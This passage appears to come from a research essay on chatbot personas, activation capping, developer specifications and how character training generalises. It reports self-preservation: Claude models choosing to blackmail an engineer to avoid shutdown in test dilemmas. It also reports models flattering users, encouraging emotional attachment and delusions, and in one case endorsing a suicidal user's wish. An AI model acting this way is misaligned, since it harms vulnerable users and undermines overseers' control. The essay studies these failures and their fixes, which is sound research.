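h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activation at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, *h·v* is the activation's position along that axis, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If the position is 2 and *τ* is 5, the formula adds 3*v* to the activation, which raises the position to 5. If the position is already above 5, the formula changes nothing.

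Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and limits and chose the best using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller.

They also reran several conversations with capping, keeping the user's messages unchanged. In one of the original conversations, a simulated user grew attached to Llama, which said "I've never interacted with anyone like you before" and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Llama suggested seeking contact with other people and recognised the user's suicidal messages as signs of distress. In another, a user believed they were discovering a new theory of AI sentience, and Qwen told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen discussed AI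 consciousness more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion.

These reruns initially changed only the activations, so they are evidence that a model's position on the axis affects whether it encourages attachment or delusions. They don't show how often capping would help, because the researchers picked the conversations as illustrations. They also don't show which stage of training is responsible, because capping can restrain a persona whether it came from pretraining or preference training.

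Capping also left some role-play intact. Qwen still played the broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A developer might therefore be able to prevent some of the harm while keeping the roles users ask for. This benefit would be hard to see in a study that counted only whether the chatbot accepted the role.

All three models are open and much less capable than today's leading ones, and Qwen ran with its reasoning switched off. Repeating the work on current models would be worthwhile, partly because their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how they reach their answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers may have to look at a model's activations instead to find out whether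 it represents an exchange as role-play.

### What developers say they want

Whether a contingency is a failure of training depends partly on what the developer was aiming for. OpenAI publishes its aims in a document called the Model Spec. Its announcement of the 29 October 2026 version, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises these aims around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent.

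In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that the Spec's guidelines are weak defaults that context can override, while a user has to be explicit to override the stronger user-level principles. A chatbot that becomes a boyfriend on request may therefore be working as intended, as long as it stays within OpenAI's firmer limits. But in the Spec OpenAI also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", so a chatbot that returns a user's affection just to please them would not be working as intended.

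The new version also has a section on context, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. Some dependence on earlier messages is therefore deliberate. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the current request. For example, a romantic chat one evening would be a poor reason to use endearments when answering a tax question the next morning.

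OpenAI has also changed how much of the persona it specifies. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The October 2026 version dropped most of the detailed style rules. It also calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant", as Constantin notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). The date of a change in the document is not a reliable date for a change in behaviour, because OpenAI says that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

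In 2025, Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described a gap of this kind in *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. She wrote that the company wanted ChatGPT to treat its own consciousness as an open question, but that its models often simply denied being conscious. Many flat denials in a log from that period would therefore have reflected what training had produced rather than what OpenAI wanted.

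Anthropic emphasizes character more than rules. Its alignment team works to "develop and implement the ideal persona" for Claude, and one of the tools is a constitution that describes how Claude should think and behave. The January 2026 version compares role-play to acting, in which Claude can play a part while keeping its own values. Anthropic also states there that it doesn't treat Claude's reports about its own consciousness as evidence, because training on documents like the constitution influences those reports.

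If one model responds to "Are you conscious?" with a careful answer about open questions and another with a denial, the most likely reason is that their developers wanted different answers or were not equally successful in training the models to give them. Stock disclaimers such as "As an AI language model" are among the few phrases that are fairly clear evidence of post-training, since people seldom write them about themselves. But they are becoming weaker evidence, because newer models' pretraining text contains many chatbot replies.

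### How far character training carries over

Developers can train on only a small share of the situations users will create, so a model's behaviour in other situations depends on how well its training generalises. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas such as one in which an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

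Researchers considered three reasons why Claude 4 models had sometimes chosen blackmail. Behavioural training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, other training might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might have left gaps. They concluded that gaps were the main cause. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, and when Claude met an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text about how an AI in a dramatic story would act.

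Training on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example replies also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A far smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users facing dilemmas produced the same improvement. The model trained on that advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests than the models trained on dilemmas the AI faced.

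In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Because the stories were not about blackmail, this supports the view that a model's expectations about AI characters influence how it behaves. Such expectations might also influence romantic behavior. Fiction contains many AIs that fall in love with people, and a chatbot in an unfamiliar emotional situation could fall back on those stories. But this is a hypothesis, since Kutasov and colleagues tested dilemmas about sabotage and blackmail, not companionship.

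In a result closer to role adoption, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Apparently some of its trained character was tied to the name. Users who develop a relationship with a chatbot often give it a new name, which could weaken the trained persona. Researchers could test this by replaying the same conversations with the user's chosen name and with the product's name, then comparing the rates of romance and sentience claims. They would need to remove the names before labelling, or the judge might take a pet name as a sign of romance.

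Later evidence is less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, in which training generalized well from some data and hardly at all from other data.

A low rate of persona shifts after a familiar message is weak evidence of a stable persona, because the developer may have trained the model on exact messages such as "I love you" and "Are you sentient?" If a model replies romantically to 2% of messages that say "I love you" but to 30% of declarations of love that come in the middle of a coding task, in another language or in a scene between named characters, the training has covered the wording more than the situation. Test sets should therefore include unusual versions of each type of user message,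 and researchers should keep some of them unpublished so that developers can't train on them.

The most direct way to find out where a contingency comes from is to save a copy of the model after each stage of training and replay the same conversations through every copy. If declarations raise the chance of romance by 40 percentage points in the base model, 15 after training on example dialogues and 35 after preference training, preference training has restored most of what the dialogues removed. A second training run that skips the example dialogues would show whether preference training has the same effect without them. AI companies could do this with their current models, and outsiders can start with OLMo 3, since the research institute Ai2 has published versions of it from successive stages of training.
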